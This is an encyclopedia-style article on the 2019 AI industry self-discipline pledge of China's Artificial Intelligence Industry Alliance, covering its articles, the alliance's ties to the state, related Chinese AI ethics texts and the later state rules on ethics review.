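# The 2019 Self-Discipline Pledge of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance

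## The alliance behind the pledge and how the pledge was issued

The Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline (人工智能行业自律公约) is a voluntary Chinese statement on the ethics and safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an association of companies, universities and state bodies, released it as a draft on 31 May 2019, and a later version is dated 8 August 2019. The draft's eighteen short articles commit signatories to general principles, such as keeping AI systems under human control, and to activities, such as reviewing their own projects for ethical risks. The draft sets no penalties for violating these commitments.

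The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance wrote the pledge after the government called for codes of conduct in a plan. The alliance has closer ties to the Chinese state than the word "industry" in its name suggests.

### The 2017 plan

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which sets out the country's ambitions in AI up to 2030. According to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, the plan calls for more research on legal, ethical and social questions. It also calls for an ethical framework for people and machines working together, and for codes of conduct for those who develop and design AI products. The pledge comes closest to these codes of conduct, since the preamble of the draft lists guiding practitioners' behaviour as one of its purposes.

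Others addressed the ethics and risks of AI before the AIIA did. In 2018 a state standards institute recommended three ethical considerations for AI, which MERICS lists as human interest, liability, and "consistency of rights and responsibilities". That October, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China had to watch for the risks of AI and keep the technology secure, reliable and controllable. "Secure/safe and controllable" (安全可控; 安全 covers both safety and security) is a standard phrase in Chinese digital policy, and it also appears in the draft pledge.

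The plan also urged companies, sectoral organisations, research bodies and universities to set up a national AI alliance together. Ngor Luong and Zachary Arnold quote this line in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (2021), their study of the AIIA for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. A three-year programme from 2016 for AI and "Internet Plus", the policy of bringing the internet into other industries, had already aimed to found the AIIA. The number of AI alliances then grew from 83 in 2017 to 190 in 2019, according to a Chinese research centre that Luong and Arnold cite.

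### The alliance

The AIIA was founded in October 2017, but sources differ on who led its founding. The English translation of the draft pledge comes from DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese digital policy and was then hosted by New America, a Washington think tank. The introduction to the copy on New America's website, *Translation* (2019), credits a group of institutions led by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Luong and Arnold also describe a group of institutions, but they name four central bodies as the group's leaders: MIIT, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and the Cyberspace Administration of China.

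The gap is probably smaller than it looks. An endnote by Luong and Arnold lists CAICT among the founding institutions, along with the standards institute that published the 2018 ethical considerations. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, writes in *Standardization at China Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA)* (2024) that the alliance started "under the guidance of" the same four bodies. Most likely, the four bodies sponsored the alliance, and institutes under them, chiefly CAICT, set it up.

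CAICT also runs the alliance's secretariat, which handles the alliance's daily business. CAICT advises the ministry, the industry's main regulator, and the research outlet MacroPolo (2021) calls it an influential government think tank that often represents the ministry's position.

Most of the alliance's work has little to do with ethics. It hosted 40 AI conferences in 2019, according to a Chinese count cited by Luong and Arnold, and it also trains staff and runs competitions. Luong and Arnold describe ten working groups, on subjects such as standards, policy and regulation, and intellectual property, which gather views from public and private partners and publish white papers. SESEC reports that by November 2024 the alliance had 1,102 members and 36 groups and committees, including one on the ethics of technology.

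iDeepWise, a company that works on brain-inspired AI, won the alliance's medical AI contest in 2018 and received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years, and 20 million yuan of investment from a state-backed fund. Luong and Arnold note that sums like these are modest but can determine whether a young company succeeds or fails. Such awards bear on how voluntary the pledge is, because a start-up that hopes to win one has a reason to go along with what the alliance proposes, whatever it thinks of ethics reviews. There is no evidence that any company signed the pledge for that reason.

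Members fall into three tiers. New America gave rough figures for each in June 2019, and Luong and Arnold counted the names on the alliance's list as it stood in March 2020.

| Tier | New America, June 2019 | Luong and Arnold, March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-chairs | 29 | 28 |
| Council (or board) members | more than 125 | 189 |
| Ordinary members | more than 250 | 350 |

The later list has 567 entries, although the alliance claimed 630 members. Luong and Arnold identified 511 companies, 31 academic institutions and 21 government entities, and the few remaining entries were mostly duplicates. Twenty-seven of the companies were subsidiaries of foreign firms. The vice-chairs in 2019 included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, Tsinghua University, Zhejiang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

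### How far this is industry regulating itself

The AIIA is officially "driven by the market and dominated by companies", and most of its members are companies. But Luong and Arnold found that state-owned enterprises and government members together make up nearly half of the vice-chairs, who form the top tier, compared with 19 percent of the middle tier and 9 percent of the ordinary members. The vice-chairs include China Mobile, the telecoms manufacturer ZTE, and two large state groups in electronics and aerospace.

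Their definition of "state-owned" is broad. It covers any company that the state's asset-supervision commission oversees and any company for which a business database lists a state-affiliated shareholder, so firms with mixed ownership can count. Only 57 companies on the whole list met even this test, which makes their concentration at the top hard to attribute to the definition.

Luong and Arnold infer from this structure that the alliance's activities probably reflect the central government's priorities, perhaps more than the companies' own where the two differ. They base this on who holds the seats and support it with a few examples, such as a contest one vice-chair ran with the alliance that promoted the joint civilian and military use of algorithms. They did not observe how the alliance reaches its decisions.

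The pledge does not fit well with the usual meaning of "industry self-regulation", in which the firms in a trade write rules for themselves, often to keep the state from doing it for them. Central ministries sponsored the alliance, a ministry's think tank runs its office, and the last article of the draft reserves to the alliance the right to revise and interpret the text. New America's introduction describes the AIIA as apparently "pseudo-official". Calling the pledge a government document would go too far, though, because private companies are also vice-chairs, and some, such as Alibaba and Tencent, are large enough to have had views of their own. It is not known which members drafted the text. The industry is supposed to follow the pledge, but the state was in a good position to influence its content.

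### Self-discipline pledges before 2019

None of this was unusual in China. "Self-discipline" (自律) is the Chinese policy term for an industry's regulation of its own conduct, usually under a state body's guidance, and signed pledges are a regular part of it. The best-documented precedent is the pledge that the Internet Society of China, an industry association, wrote for internet companies in 2002. Its Chinese title is the same as the AI pledge's, except that it includes "China" and has "internet" instead of "artificial intelligence".

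By July 2002 more than 300 companies and organisations had signed, including the American company Yahoo, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *New regulations require Internet companies to censor news* (2002). The Associated Press (2002) also found universities and government offices on the list. According to a company notice from Tencent (2002), representatives of Tencent and some twenty other firms signed in Guangdong province on 29 June 2002, on behalf of 61 internet enterprises there, at an event that the provincial communications regulator helped organise.

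Much of what they signed concerned the state's control of information. DigiChina's English version of the text, *China Internet Sector Self-Discipline Convention* (2002), lists patriotism first among the basic principles. Signatories promised to monitor what users posted, to delete harmful material promptly, and not to spread information that harms national security or social stability. The Committee to Protect Journalists saw the pledge, together with new rules on online publishing, as a step backward for free expression. In this case, companies used self-discipline to take on duties that the state wanted performed.

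The 2002 pledge also had enforcement procedures. Any member could report another to the Internet Society, which could investigate, circulate its findings to all members, and reprimand the offender internally or remove it from the membership. The Society had to publish regular lists of who had joined and left. Amendments to the pledge needed the agreement of two-thirds of the members.

The 2019 draft has no equivalent provisions. It has signatories accept supervision by society and promises to build up industry supervision gradually, but it names no one to receive complaints. It leaves revision to the alliance without mentioning a vote. The Internet Society may have made little use of its powers, but in 2002 anyone could look up which companies had promised what.

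Self-discipline pledges spread in the years between. *China's Largest Internet Portals Enter Into Another Self-Discipline* (2004), a notice from the US government's Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), records a pledge by online news providers in December 2003 and an "honesty" alliance of three big portals in September 2004. Similar texts followed for online copyright (DigiChina's *China Internet Network Copyright Self-Discipline Convention*, 2005) and for search (DigiChina's *Self-Discipline Convention for Internet Search Engine Services*, 2012). When the AIIA drafted its pledge, its larger members were already familiar with such documents, and Tencent had been signing them for seventeen years. According to New America, terms like "self-discipline" and "secure/safe and controllable" let the draft fit in with the rest of Chinese digital governance, even though its contents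 were fairly general.

### From the May draft to the August version

The AIIA published the draft on 31 May 2019 and took comments from its members and the public until 30 June. DigiChina's translation of that draft appeared on 17 June and remains the English text in circulation.

CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites a later version of the pledge, from an AIIA file dated 8 August 2019, less than six weeks after the comment period closed. The date suggests that the alliance issued this text after the consultation, and CAICT, which runs the alliance's secretariat, was in a position to know which version was authoritative. But the date does not show when the alliance formally adopted the pledge, whether it held a ceremony or vote, or whether the comments changed anything. The file itself has not been found, though it may be on the alliance's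 website. Any description in English of the pledge's wording is therefore based on the draft, which could differ from the August version.

It is also uncertain who signed the pledge. New America's introduction said in June 2019 that it was unclear whether all AIIA members would sign a final version. Three days later Tai and Webster (2019), in *DigiChina Digest*, the project's newsletter, described the signatories as "not yet specified". No list has surfaced since, so it is risky to treat the membership figures as a measure of support. The alliance that issued the pledge had more than 400 members, and Baidu and Huawei were among its vice-chairs, but neither fact shows that either company signed.

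### Two English names

English-language writers call the document either a "joint pledge" or a "convention". Both terms translate 公约, which can mean a treaty between states or a set of rules that the members of a group agree to keep. DigiChina used "Joint Pledge" for the 2019 AI text. The older translations on its site, which come from a blog by Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, use "Convention" for the same word in the internet pledges of 2002, 2005 and 2012. The Internet Society of China used "pledge" in its own English version of the 2002 text, which survives in CECC's *Public Pledge of Self-Regulation and Professional Ethics for China's Internet Industry* (2002).

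That version also translates 自律 as "self-regulation and professional ethics", where DigiChina uses "self-discipline". "Self-regulation" reads more naturally in English, but it suggests an industry keeping the state at a distance, which is not how these pledges came about. "Convention" is also misleading because it sounds like international law, and the AI pledge is not a treaty between governments.

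## What the eighteen articles ask of signatories

In New America's translation, the draft of 31 May 2019 has a short preamble and eighteen articles in four chapters. The chapters cover aims for AI in general, principles for AI systems, activities for signatories, and rules about the pledge itself. The August version may differ on any of these points.

The preamble is written on behalf of companies, universities, research institutes and industry bodies that develop, make or run AI. It does not list government departments, although some are members of the alliance.

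### Aims (Articles 1–4)

The first four articles set goals for AI development but assign signatories no specific tasks. Under Article 1, AI development should keep human beings at the centre and uphold basic rights such as freedom and dignity. Article 2 adds social progress and people's well-being, Article 3 adds fairness, and Article 4 adds avoiding harm to society and the public.

Most of this is hard to disagree with, but two clauses deserve closer attention. Article 3 warns against making disadvantaged people worse off, which someone could in principle check by comparing their position before and after a system is introduced. Article 1 calls for preventing AI from "weakening and replacing humanity's position". The draft does not define this phrase. It could refer to workers losing their jobs, officials deferring to software, or machines escaping human control, and each reading would need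 different precautions.

### Principles for systems (Articles 5–9)

Under Article 5, headed "Secure/safe and controllable", signatories promise to keep systems safe and reliable throughout their life cycle, to evaluate their risks, and to make them more robust and harder to tamper with. They also promise to ensure that people can supervise a system and promptly take over from it, so that a loss of control does no damage.

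Someone watching a screen can supervise, but taking over also requires a control that works when the software fails, permission to use it, and enough time. A driver may have a second or two, while a bank clerk reviewing a loan refusal may have days. "Promptly" has to cover both cases, so it sets no specific time limit for engineers to design for.

Article 6, on transparency, is the most technically ambitious. Under it, signatories should be able to describe, monitor and reproduce a system's decision-making, its data structures, and even the intentions of the people who built and deployed it. Reproducing a decision means getting the same result from the same input and software version, which is possible if the company has kept both. Tracing a decision means working back from the outcome to the data and software version that produced it.

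The article also calls for explainable logic, which is much harder to achieve. A neural network computes its output from millions of learned numbers, and its engineers can often reproduce a decision exactly without being able to explain it. Read literally, Article 6 would rule out much of the AI that the alliance's members were selling in 2019, but its opening words, "continuously improve", suggest a less strict reading. The draft also does not specify who should receive the explanation, so a company could comply by keeping good internal records without showing them to anyone.

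Under Article 7, signatories should collect and use personal data only where this is legal, legitimate and necessary. They should also protect minors more strictly and guard against leaks.

Article 8 asks signatories to settle rights and duties at each stage from research to operation, so that whoever is responsible for a harm can be identified quickly. The draft also has signatories "advocate" new forms of insurance within existing law, but it does not require anyone to buy cover. Insurance could pay a victim while the software developer, the manufacturer and the operator are still arguing over blame. Insurers that charge more for risky systems also give companies a reason to make them safer, but if premiums do not reflect risk, insurance may make companies less careful.

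Article 9 asks signatories to pursue broad goals such as cooperation across borders and disciplines. It also asks them to aim for diverse research staff and comprehensive training data, and to keep testing algorithms for discrimination by race, gender, nationality, age or religious belief. The testing clause is probably the easiest to check because it names both an activity and the groups to compare, but it does not specify how large a difference between groups counts as discrimination.

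### Activities (Articles 10–14)

The third chapter covers the organisations themselves rather than their systems. Article 10 calls on signatories to build ethical principles into all their AI work and carry out ethics reviews. It also calls for codes of behaviour for practitioners and the gradual construction of "industry supervision mechanisms". The draft pledge does not specify who sits on a review, which projects need one, or whether a reviewer can stop a project. State rules later addressed ethics reviews, and the draft regulation in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* requires developers to set up or outsource review committees.

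Under Article 11, "Formulate standards", signatories should help write technical standards, make ethical principles measurable, and build the capacity to assess systems against them. A standard for controllability could limit the number of seconds between an alarm and a human takeover, and one for fairness could limit the gap in error rates between men and women. Limits like these would let laboratories test systems against Articles 5 to 9. The companies that help write the standards have the relevant expertise, but they would also have an incentive to keep the tests easy because their own systems would be tested.

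Article 12 encourages signatories to share tools and data, and to "break data islands and platform monopolies". Data islands are stores of data that different organisations keep apart. The goal is surprising for an alliance whose vice-chairs include Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, though signatories need only "strive" for it. Article 13 covers public education, ethics training for practitioners, and retraining for people whose jobs AI has replaced. It also asks signatories to calm public worries about AI and to raise awareness of safety, aims that could conflict when the worries are justified. Article 14 asks signatories to keep researching the potential risks of AI and to improve their practice as the industry develops.

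### An invented example: a face-recognition gate

Suppose a company signs the pledge and sells a face-recognition gate to a housing compound with 2,000 residents. Another firm supplies the cameras, and a property manager runs the gate. The duties in this example come from Articles 5 to 10 of the draft.

| Article | What the company would do | Who must act | By when | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
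| 5 | Test the gate against photographs and masks, and fit a manual release | The company, but the manager has to provide a guard | Takeover "promptly"; no date for the tests | A guard who cannot open the gate during a fault |
| 6 | Record how the gate reaches each decision, and keep what is needed to repeat it | The company, and the manager if it holds the records | No date | Engineers who cannot reproduce or account for a refusal |
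| 7 | Collect only the images that entry requires, with extra care for children's | Whoever collects or stores the images | Whenever it handles the data | A store of passers-by's faces |
| 8 | Divide duties by contract with the camera firm and the manager, and support new insurance | The company and its partners | Early enough to identify the responsible party "promptly" after harm | An injured resident whom each firm sends to another |
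| 9 | Train on varied faces and compare error rates between groups | The company | "Continually", with no interval | No test records, or a known gap that nobody tries to close |
| 10 | Hold an ethics review and help to build industry supervision | The company for the review; nobody in particular for supervision | No date for the review; supervision "progressively" | No trace of a review |

If the manager has not signed the pledge, the company can fit a manual release, but the pledge gives the company no power to make the manager station a guard beside the release.

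The articles can also conflict. The company needs the camera image to reproduce a disputed refusal under Article 6, but the necessity principle in Article 7 is a reason to delete it. The draft does not rank the two duties or set a period for keeping images.

Discrimination is even harder. Suppose 600 of the residents are over 70, everyone enters twice a day, and the gate wrongly refuses 4 percent of attempts by the over-70s and 1 percent of everyone else's. Each day, it would wrongly refuse older residents 48 times and the other 1,400 residents 28 times. People over 70 would face 63 percent of the errors, though they make up only 30 percent of the compound.

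The draft does not settle whether the company has broken Article 9. The company has tested by age, as the article requires, and can honestly report that it is working on the problem. A critic could still reasonably call the gap discrimination, and the company could call it a technical limit. The company could make the gate accept a weaker match for older faces, but that might let in more strangers, which is a problem under Article 5.

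### What the draft leaves out

In the example, the draft's lack of deadlines and thresholds comes up repeatedly. Three more gaps appear once someone suspects a breach. The draft does not require signatories to report accidents, test results or ethics reviews, names no body to hear complaints, and sets no penalties, not even removal from a list of signatories.

Article 16 provides only for "society's supervision", which presumably means scrutiny by customers, journalists and the public. But a resident of the compound would know only that the gate had not opened for her. She could not calculate the 63 percent without the company's records, which it does not have to publish.

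Article 15 commits signatories to obey laws, regulations and state provisions on AI, which they were already required to do. Courts and regulators can punish a signatory that breaks the law, but this would not be enforcement of the pledge. Article 18 gives the alliance the power to interpret the pledge, including when a signatory and a critic disagree about its meaning.

In DigiChina's English translation, Article 9 forbids discrimination against "users", which covers a resident at the gate but perhaps not a passer-by whom the camera films. This matters because of how some Chinese developers were using face recognition at the time. TechNode, an outlet that covers Chinese technology, pointed to a 2018 research paper, with funding from China's national science foundation, on models that identify people's ethnicity. It contrasted such work and the state's mass surveillance with the ethical principles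 that Chinese institutions were publishing in 2019. TechNode was criticizing the Beijing AI Principles, another text from that spring, but the criticism fits the pledge at least as well, because someone under police surveillance is not a "user" in the ordinary sense and the police are not among the parties in the preamble.

These weaknesses were common far beyond China. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice, described a large gap between principles and practice. It warned that without more practical guidance, organisations might still engage in "ethics bluewashing", claiming to be ethical for the sake of appearances.

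### The case for general wording

There is still a good argument for writing a first common text this way. The alliance's members include telecoms companies, medical AI start-ups and universities, and a takeover time that suits a car would make no sense for software that reads X-rays. Precise rules would have needed either hundreds of pages or a much smaller group of signatories. New America thought the draft could be an important common starting point for Chinese efforts in AI.

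The draft also provides for more detailed rules. Article 17 supports organisations that write self-discipline norms for particular industries based on the pledge, and Article 11 calls for measurable standards. For instance, an association of security-equipment makers could set a maximum gap in error rates for entry gates and specify how long images are kept. The alliance became somewhat more specific in December 2024, when companies signed commitments that include safety teams and rigorous model testing, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), an entry in AGORA's AI policy database.

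This defence works only if someone writes the detailed rules. Article 17 does not assign that task or set a deadline, so until the rules exist, a company can sign the pledge and change very little.

### Two other Chinese texts from the same weeks

The pledge was one of three Chinese statements on AI ethics that appeared within about three weeks. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute backed by the Ministry of Science and Technology and the city government, led the release of another, the Beijing AI Principles. TechNode and New America date the principles to 28 May 2019, but Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), published on 26 May, gives the launch date as 25 May. The online version of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* has the same date and lists Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences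 as lead drafter.

Peking University, Tsinghua University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences endorsed the principles. So did the Artificial Intelligence Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance (AITISA), which is a different body from the AIIA despite the similar name. TechNode lists Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as individual endorsers, but Xinhua mentions them only as members of an industry league that took part.

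The Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence followed on 17 June. They were written by an expert committee that the Ministry of Science and Technology had set up in March under Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. New America lists seven members: four from universities, one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and one each from the retailer JD.com and the face-recognition company Megvii. The member from the academy was Yi Zeng, which may help explain why the committee's text resembles the Beijing principles.

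The pledge came from a different part of the government. Danit Gal, a technology adviser to a United Nations panel on digital cooperation, compared the three texts in an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation. Gal attributes the pledge to CAICT, with backing from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and after consultation with a range of interested parties. This attribution fits CAICT's position in the alliance.

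All three texts call for AI that serves human well-being, treats people fairly, respects privacy and stays under control. They also favour transparency, clear responsibility, education and cooperation across borders, and all three criticise platform monopolies. None sets penalties. Gal found that all three largely match principles from other countries, and *From What to How* likewise found the Beijing text remarkably similar to European and OECD frameworks.

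The pledge has the weakest privacy protections of the three texts. The Beijing principles call for informed consent and ways to revoke data and services. The Governance Principles call for a right to know, a right to choose, and better ways to withdraw permission. The draft pledge includes none of these. A resident who wanted the gate company to delete her facial data would find more support in either of the other texts.

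The Beijing principles go furthest on long-term risk. They encourage research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, and of superintelligence, which would far exceed them. They also warn against a "malicious AI race". The Governance Principles are vaguer. In the Chinese text (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, 2019), the last principle calls for continuing research into the potential risks of "future, more advanced AI" (未来更高级人工智能). Article 14 of the pledge mentions only the potential risks of AI development. Its clauses on loss of control and humanity's position could apply to far more powerful systems, but they apply equally to simple malfunctions, such as a faulty gate.

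The texts also differ on how people and machines should relate. The Governance Principles promote "human-machine harmony", and the Beijing principles refer to a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis", which Yi Zeng connects with the Chinese idea that forms of life evolve in harmony rather than in competition. Gal finds this attention to how humans and AI shape each other unusual, because most documents in the field put humans at the centre. Article 1 of the pledge also puts humans at the centre, and it treats AI as a possible threat to their position. It is hard to name a product that would satisfy only one of the two approaches.

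The pledge is strongest on supervision within the industry. Gal calls Article 10 "unique in the global landscape as well as the Chinese one" because, if the pledge "materialises", ethics reviews, self-governance and industry supervision would bring much stronger implementation, enforcement and oversight than principles usually have.

The claim holds among the three Chinese texts. The Governance Principles call for an accountability mechanism and the Beijing principles call for systems that others can audit, but neither mentions ethics reviews or supervision by the industry. But "enforcement" overstates what Article 10 provides. A company could satisfy its review clause by having its own managers meet and approve every project, without keeping minutes.

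## How the pledge was put into practice, and assessments of its effect

Within a year and a half, the alliance began work on the measurable principles and assessments that Article 11 of the draft calls for. It issued its Guidelines for Trustworthy AI Operations in September 2020, and that year it also carried out its first assessments of commercial products, covering 16 systems from 11 companies.

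The best evidence linking this work to the pledge is the white paper on trustworthy AI that CAICT published in July 2021 with a research lab of the retailer JD.com. CAICT uses "trustworthy AI" to mean a method for turning ethical principles into requirements for companies, products and tests.

### Five articles and five characteristics

CAICT and JD Explore Academy list five characteristics of trustworthy AI, which they say they drew from the pledge, the 2020 guidelines and a survey of 84 ethics documents. The five match Articles 5 to 9 of the draft pledge, in the same order. The tests in the last column of the table come from a set of CAICT slides, *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (Wang, 2023). The pairing follows the slides' order.

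| Draft pledge, 2019 | White paper, 2021 | CAICT's tests, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5: secure/safe and controllable | Reliable and controllable | Security and robustness |
| Article 6: transparent and explainable | Transparent and explainable | Reproducibility |
| Article 7: protect privacy | Data protection | Review of how data is collected, used and stored |
| Article 8: clarify responsibilities | Clear responsibilities | Traceability |
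| Article 9: diversity and inclusivity | Diversity and inclusiveness | Fairness |

CAICT could have arrived at its five characteristics without the pledge, so the match is not conclusive. Wang also cites a compendium of 84 ethics documents, presumably the same 84, and finds that such documents converge on transparency, security, fairness, accountability and privacy protection, which are the same five ideas under slightly different names. MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021) points out that the white paper's list almost exactly matches one that the consulting firm Deloitte had published a year earlier.

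Smaller details are better evidence of borrowing. Article 6 of the draft includes an unusual provision that signatories should be able to describe the intentions of a system's developers, and CAICT's 2023 framework includes an explanation of the system's intent. Article 8 promotes new forms of insurance, and CAICT and JD Explore Academy recommend developing commercial AI insurance. These overlaps and the white paper's acknowledgement make it likely that the pledge contributed to CAICT's framework. But CAICT also runs the alliance's secretariat, so the pledge may have reflected CAICT's existing views.

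### From human takeover to a shutdown button

The white paper turns the human takeover promised in Article 5 into three more practical measures: backup plans, takeover by staff, and a "one-button shutdown". These are a clear improvement on the wording of the pledge because an inspector can check them by reading the plan, finding out who is on duty and testing the button.

Shutting a system down can cause harm that taking it over would avoid, though. Someone who takes over a car can steer it to the side of the road, but switching off its software at speed may cause an accident. An entry gate that loses power could lock residents in during a fire unless the backup plan makes it open by default. The button therefore depends on the other two measures, and the right combination differs from product to product.

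The same idea appears in the ethics-review rules the government issued in April 2026. Reviewers must consider whether "users" can control, guide and intervene in a system's basic operation, and whether the developer has plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies. The draft pledge refers to "humans", which is broader. The user of a hiring tool, for example, is probably the recruiter, so the rule would not necessarily help a rejected applicant. Like the pledge, the rules set no time limit for intervening.

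### What the product tests measured

It is unclear what the alliance's assessors measured in 2020 or how the 16 systems scored. Even if all 11 companies involved belonged to the alliance, they would have made up only about 2 percent of the 511 companies on its membership list that March.

In April 2021 CAICT launched what MacroPolo calls its first official "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" programme and invited companies to submit products. Given CAICT's role in the alliance, the programme probably continued the 2020 assessments under CAICT's own name. Companies that volunteer probably expect to do well, so their results would be a poor guide to the industry.

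CAICT's 2023 framework gives the best indication of what the tests involve. A robustness test checks whether a system still works when conditions change or someone tries to fool it. Wang mentions a reported case in which the company RealAI unlocked 19 phones with specially made glasses. Security and robustness tests ought to catch this kind of weakness. Traceability depends on the system's logs. The data review is closer to an audit, because the assessor examines how a company handles information.

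Fairness is the least developed. The slides take their definition from a talk at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which said fairness means that AI "treats all users fairly". This definition is circular and, like Article 9, gives assessors no threshold.

MacroPolo expected the early evaluations to be crude but to improve. It compared them to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest that measured and spurred progress in computer vision, and suggested that benchmarks for robustness or explainability could do the same. Progress has been harder than the comparison implies. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance that builds on the 2021 white paper, describes defences for AI as still exploratory and safety testing as more difficult than in traditional network and data security.

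### Ethics review becomes a state requirement

The state later filled in, in two steps, much of what Article 10 leaves open about ethics reviews.

The first was the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), issued with nine other bodies and in force since 1 December 2023. Organisations working in fields such as life sciences, medicine and AI must set up an ethics committee if their research involves sensitive areas. A committee needs at least seven members, including people with a background in ethics or law and people from outside the organisation. Approval requires the votes of two-thirds of the members present at a meeting, and the committee can later suspend or end a project. The committee must register on a national platform, and the organisation must report on its work every year.

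The second step was a set of trial measures specifically for AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies adopted them on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), and published them in early April. The measures cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development.

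Article 9 of the rule requires committees "in accordance with" the 2023 measures, which means only organisations whose research involves sensitive areas need one. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), the blog post that provides this unofficial full translation, summarises the rule more broadly, as applying to every university, research institution and company that develops AI. The August 2025 draft, which CSET translated, required a committee from any organisation with "the necessary prerequisites".

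An organisation without a committee must still have a project reviewed if the measures cover it. It can hire a service centre, a specialised body that local authorities or ministries set up and supervise. The table is based on Geopolitechs' translation of the final text.

| Kind of project | Who reviews it | Time limit for the review | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary project within the scope | The organisation's committee or a service centre, with at least five committee members at the meeting | 30 days, with extensions for complex cases | Generally at least every 12 months |
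| Everyday level of risk, or a minor change to an approved project | Two or more committee members | Set by the reviewing body | Set by the reviewing body |
| Project on the high-risk list | The committee or centre, then a panel of experts that the authorities organise | 30 days for each stage | Generally at least every 6 months |
| Public emergency | The committee or centre, under a fast procedure | Generally 72 hours | Strengthened, with no fixed interval |

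The high-risk list covers three kinds of system: those that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; those able to sway public opinion or mobilise people; and those that make highly autonomous decisions where safety or health is at stake. A product may be exempt from the expert stage if it already needs registration or approval under China's rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis (which includes deepfakes) or generative AI, and if those rules already cover ethics. This could exempt many well-known products, though they would still need the first review.

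Applicants must describe their algorithms, data sources, testing methods and intended users, and submit a risk assessment with a plan for handling the risks. Reviewers then consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. If its project fell within the scope, the company behind the face-recognition gate would have to justify its choice of training data and its precautions against discrimination to a committee that could refuse approval.

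The new system still has weaknesses. Most reviews are done inside the organisation that wants the project to go ahead, although the 2023 measures require it to let the committee work independently. The annual reports go to a state platform, so a resident who wanted the gate's error rates would not necessarily get them, but the 2023 measures give any individual the right to complain to the company or the authorities. The 2026 measures create no penalties of their own, as SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) notes, and violations fall under existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress.

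### Whether the pledge led to these rules

Article 10 and the 2026 measures have similarities that suggest a link but do not prove one. They address the same subject, five of the measures' six review topics match Articles 5 to 9 of the pledge, and the sixth, well-being, matches Article 2. CAICT also belongs to the ministry that led work on the measures, and the ministry's officials very probably knew of the pledge.

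That does not show that regulators used the pledge. The 2026 measures name as their basis a law on scientific and technological progress, a 2022 policy document on science ethics, and the 2023 measures, which cite the same law and policy document. Neither set of measures names the pledge. This is weak evidence against influence, since regulators would normally cite laws and official policies as the basis for measures, even if they had taken ideas from a voluntary text.

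The August 2025 draft is more revealing because it left privacy out of both its list of principles and its list of matters for review. Privacy appears in both only in the final version. The draft pledge has an article on privacy, and CAICT's framework includes data protection. Officials who had started from either document would probably have included privacy from the beginning, unless they thought China's personal information law already covered it.

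The review system was more likely modeled on the review of medical research. The 2023 measures address research on people and laboratory animals first, then data and algorithms, and they call for informed consent forms from applicants. Four of the seven entries on their high-risk list concern biology or medicine, such as those on altering human embryos and implanting devices in the brain. The ministries seem to have extended an existing kind of review to AI. The pledge may have made the idea more familiar to AI companies, but the state had other reasons to introduce it and already had a procedure to copy.

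### What companies did

In a 2021 study, MERICS described the pledge as one of three "seminal" Chinese documents on AI ethics, alongside the Beijing AI Principles and the Governance Principles. It credited the pledge and the Beijing principles with focusing on practical goals and measures. However, it found that while many companies had published principles or done research on ethics, few had turned these commitments into concrete procedures. MERICS could not tell whether the declarations were changing how companies developed products.

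Some of this activity also came before the pledge. Tencent issued its own AI principles in 2018, and MERICS considered them the most detailed that any Chinese company had produced. A company that already had principles could endorse the pledge without changing anything.

Megvii, which sells face recognition, was one of the few companies with an internal structure for AI governance. Xinmin Weekly (2020) reported that its chief executive, Yin Qi, told the 2020 World AI Conference that Megvii was the first AI company in China to set up an AI governance committee, which it did in July 2019. Yin compared unresolved conflicts between AI and ethics or law to "time bombs" that could destroy a company. The committee was supposed to advise the board based on internal investigations and reports from whistleblowers. But one foreign expert whom Megvii listed as a member denied ever having joined. MERICS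 found it unclear whether the committee had changed anything.

The date falls between the draft pledge and the August version, so the pledge could explain the timing. So could the commercial and legal reasons Yin gave, or the fact that Megvii had a representative on the expert committee that wrote the Governance Principles that June.

The most serious problem that MERICS raises is that the government, which supports AI companies, is often also a major customer. Companies that made ethical commitments also sold the security services face recognition and tools for analysing ethnic minorities. An internal ethics committee would have to turn down an important client to stop such a sale. The pledge gives the committee little help, because Article 15 binds signatories to state provisions and no article restricts sales to the police.

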